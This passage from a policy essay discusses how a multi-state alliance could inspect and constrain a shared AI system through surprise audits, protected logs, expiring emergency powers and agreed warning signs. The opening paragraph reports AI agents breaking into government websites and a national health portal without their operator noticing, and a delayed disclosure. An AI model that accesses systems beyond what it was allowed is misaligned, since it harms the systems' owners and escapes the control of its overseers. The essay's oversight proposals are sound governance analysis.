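Unlike the shopkeeper, people whom the system has secretly tracked do not know that anything went wrong, so inspectors have to look for abuses that nobody has reported. They cannot rely on the operator to report everything. Görgen, a critic of the industry, recounts that OpenAI did not notice when its agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that another agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but it did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox.

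Inspectors of the alliance's systems would need to see:

- the version that is actually running, on any day and without notice, so that they can compare it with the approved one;
- records of every order, refusal and emergency login, with a copy outside A that A's operators cannot edit;
- every instruction that a government gives the operator, including secret ones;
- staff, in private and with protection from dismissal.

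Unannounced visits matter because an operator can restore the approved version before an expected visit. If A ran an altered version on one day in ten, a single surprise visit would have a 10% chance of catching it, and 20 visits on random days would have an 88% chance of catching it at least once. Continuous records would do better if A could not falsify them.

The inspectors must also visit the governments that use the system. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so an inspector who examined only the company would have learned little about surveillance.

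A will object, with reason, that such access exposes its trade and military secrets. Inspectors could examine the most sensitive material on A's premises, take no copies and report only whether A had kept the rules. The other members would then have to trust the inspectors, so each team should include people from at least two states other than A.

Whoever funds the inspectors can weaken them by cutting their budget, so a fixed share of the alliance's fees should go to the inspectorate without a yearly vote. The members could nominate a pool of qualified people, and a lottery could pick each team from that pool, excluding citizens of the inspected state. Limiting inspectors to a single six-year term, and barring them from jobs at AI suppliers for two years afterwards, would give them less reason to please anyone who might reappoint or hire them. The same rules should apply when they inspect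 J's police.

#### When a state refuses access

A refusal to give access is evidence of a violation, but not proof. Suppose J thinks there is a 10% chance that A is hiding a violation. If A would refuse access 80% of the time when it was hiding one and 10% of the time when it was only protecting secrets, a refusal raises the chance to 47%. J should act on that figure, but in a way it can reverse if A turns out to be innocent.

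The treaty should specify automatic consequences, because A has 40 votes in any decision about whether to punish it. For example, A might have 48 hours to admit a substitute team. If it didn't, the inspectors would tell all members and the public. After a week, members' equipment would reject new versions of the model, except for urgent repairs that an outside engineer had checked. After 30 days, members would pay their fees into a blocked account and start moving essential work to their fallbacks. A could end all these measures by admitting the team. But it could retaliate by cutting off the service, so members without a fallback would be reluctant to let the later steps begin.

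### The checks available in 2026

Existing rules would give the ten states only part of this. The EU has the strongest powers over companies. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission could also fine providers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the 3% limit would be about $138m, based on its 2025 revenue. But the act does not apply to AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts international organisations that use AI in police cooperation with EU states, if they offer adequate safeguards. The act might therefore not cover an alliance's public-safety system.

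Illinois's audit law binds the companies it covers but gives state officials no authority over how the federal government uses a model, and Congress could override it. A foreign buyer should check who chose the auditor and ask for the audit itself, because a certificate doesn't show what the auditor examined or what the company withheld.

The laboratories' pledges go further on access but have less force. ANI reported in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development" that in September 2026 Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, and OpenAI promised to match it. These evaluators could notice problems that a yearly audit would miss. Their value depends on whether the company can dismiss them and whether they can publish their findings without its permission.

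The White House accord of 29 September leaves audits to the companies' own boards and recommends internal controls and a team to prevent unintended intrusions. According to Görgen, the speaker of the House of Representatives mentioned "consequences" for breaking the accord but did not specify them. The leading laboratories also plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, which would help define how companies report incidents.

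The UN's scientific panel has the widest membership, but it cannot compel anyone to act. It can give small states an assessment that does not come from an AI supplier, which may help them decide what to ask for in a treaty. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the General Assembly resolution on the panel's terms of reference among the UN's recent steps.

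| Check | Whom it binds | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Companies that offer models in the EU | The European Commission |
| Illinois's audit law | The companies it covers | The state of Illinois |
| Pledges of embedded evaluators | Nobody, unless a contract makes them enforceable | The company itself |
| White House accord | Nobody | Each company's board |
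| UN scientific panel | Nobody | Nobody |

None of the five could stop the government of a host state outside the EU from misusing a system. More broadly, Chesterman, who worked on the UN advisory body's report on AI, cites the report's 2024 estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. The ten states would have to write any limits on A's government into their own treaty.

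### Emergency powers

Those limits are most likely to fail in a crisis, when members may have good reasons to let someone act without the usual approvals. If a cyberattack is shutting down power stations in four states, the operators cannot wait for a council meeting. But a government that likes its new powers can find reasons to keep them. With the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, for example, legislators had to ask what would persuade the commerce secretary to lift it, and he could reimpose it himself.

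Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions have come only after crises. That is a reason for the ten states to agree on emergency rules in advance, because during a blackout whoever runs the grid can dictate the terms.

The treaty should state precisely what triggers emergency powers, because "a threat to stability" could describe a blackout, a strike or an election. For the dispatch system, a better trigger is grid frequency staying below a stated level for five minutes, according to meters that at least three states own. This would prevent A from declaring an emergency by falsifying its own readings. For emergencies that don't fit a formula, the treaty could accept a declaration by any six states, with written reasons that the tribunal can review.

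The first emergency period should be short, perhaps 72 hours, which is long enough for operators to restart power stations and for ministers to meet. The declaration should list the powers it grants, such as moving electricity between states without the normal approvals. It should never allow anyone to change the voting rules, close a member's accounts, use force without the required keys, delete records, or suspend the tribunal or the inspectors.

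*Renewal by a different body.* The operators who hold the powers should have no say in extending them. Six of the nine states other than A could approve a first extension of 30 days, and the tribunal would also have to approve any later one. Suppose an emergency has ended, but the body that decides on renewal still has a 90% chance of renewing the powers each month. The powers then have a 28% chance of surviving 12 renewals. If a more independent body has a 50% chance of renewing them each month, the chance falls to 0.02%. The renewing body would not be independent if its members got all their information from A's operators, so the inspectors should report to it directly.

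Emergency powers should expire automatically unless somebody renews them, so that nobody has to persuade A to give them back. The members can build this into the equipment by issuing emergency permissions as digital certificates with an end date, which each state's devices check against their own clocks.

Automatic expiry could end the powers during a genuine emergency if the states fail to meet in time to renew them. Control would then return to each state's engineers, who could cope only if their fallback worked. A longer first term would reduce this risk but give anyone abusing the powers more time.

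The alliance's emergency powers should be temporary, but the tribunal that checks them should be permanent. The UN ombudsperson's mandate, by contrast, lapses unless the Security Council renews it, as it most recently did in June 2024 for 36 months.

### Warning signs and responses

A government may evade these limits without openly breaking them, for example by repeatedly renewing an emergency or leaving an inspector's post vacant. The inspectors should therefore publish the same few figures every quarter, and the members should agree in advance how they will respond to changes in each one. Some changes will have innocent explanations. For example, human reviewers may overturn fewer alerts because the system has improved, or because they have stopped reading the alerts. Inspectors can find out which by inserting alerts they know to be wrong.

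| Warning sign (invented thresholds) | Response |
|---|---|
| A second renewal of the same emergency powers | The tribunal holds a public hearing; the powers lapse if nobody shows that the trigger still applies |
| A rule or model version changes without the required vote | Members' equipment returns to the last approved version; inspectors trace who made the change |
| Human reviews fall by a fifth in a quarter, or reviewers miss more than one planted error in ten | The system makes fewer decisions until the reviewers can keep up |
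| A state refuses or delays an inspection | The automatic steps begin after 48 hours |
| Outsiders discover an incident that the operator had not reported | Inspectors search the past year's records for others; the operator pays for the search |
| The alliance rejects claims as "political", or leaves awards unpaid for 90 days | Its immunity ends for those claims, and the victims can go to their own courts |
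| A member cancels two cut-off drills in a row | Its government counts only the fallback it last proved, and delays giving the alliance any new work |
| The inspectorate's budget falls, or a post stays empty for three months | The money comes directly from fees, and a lottery fills the post from the existing pool |
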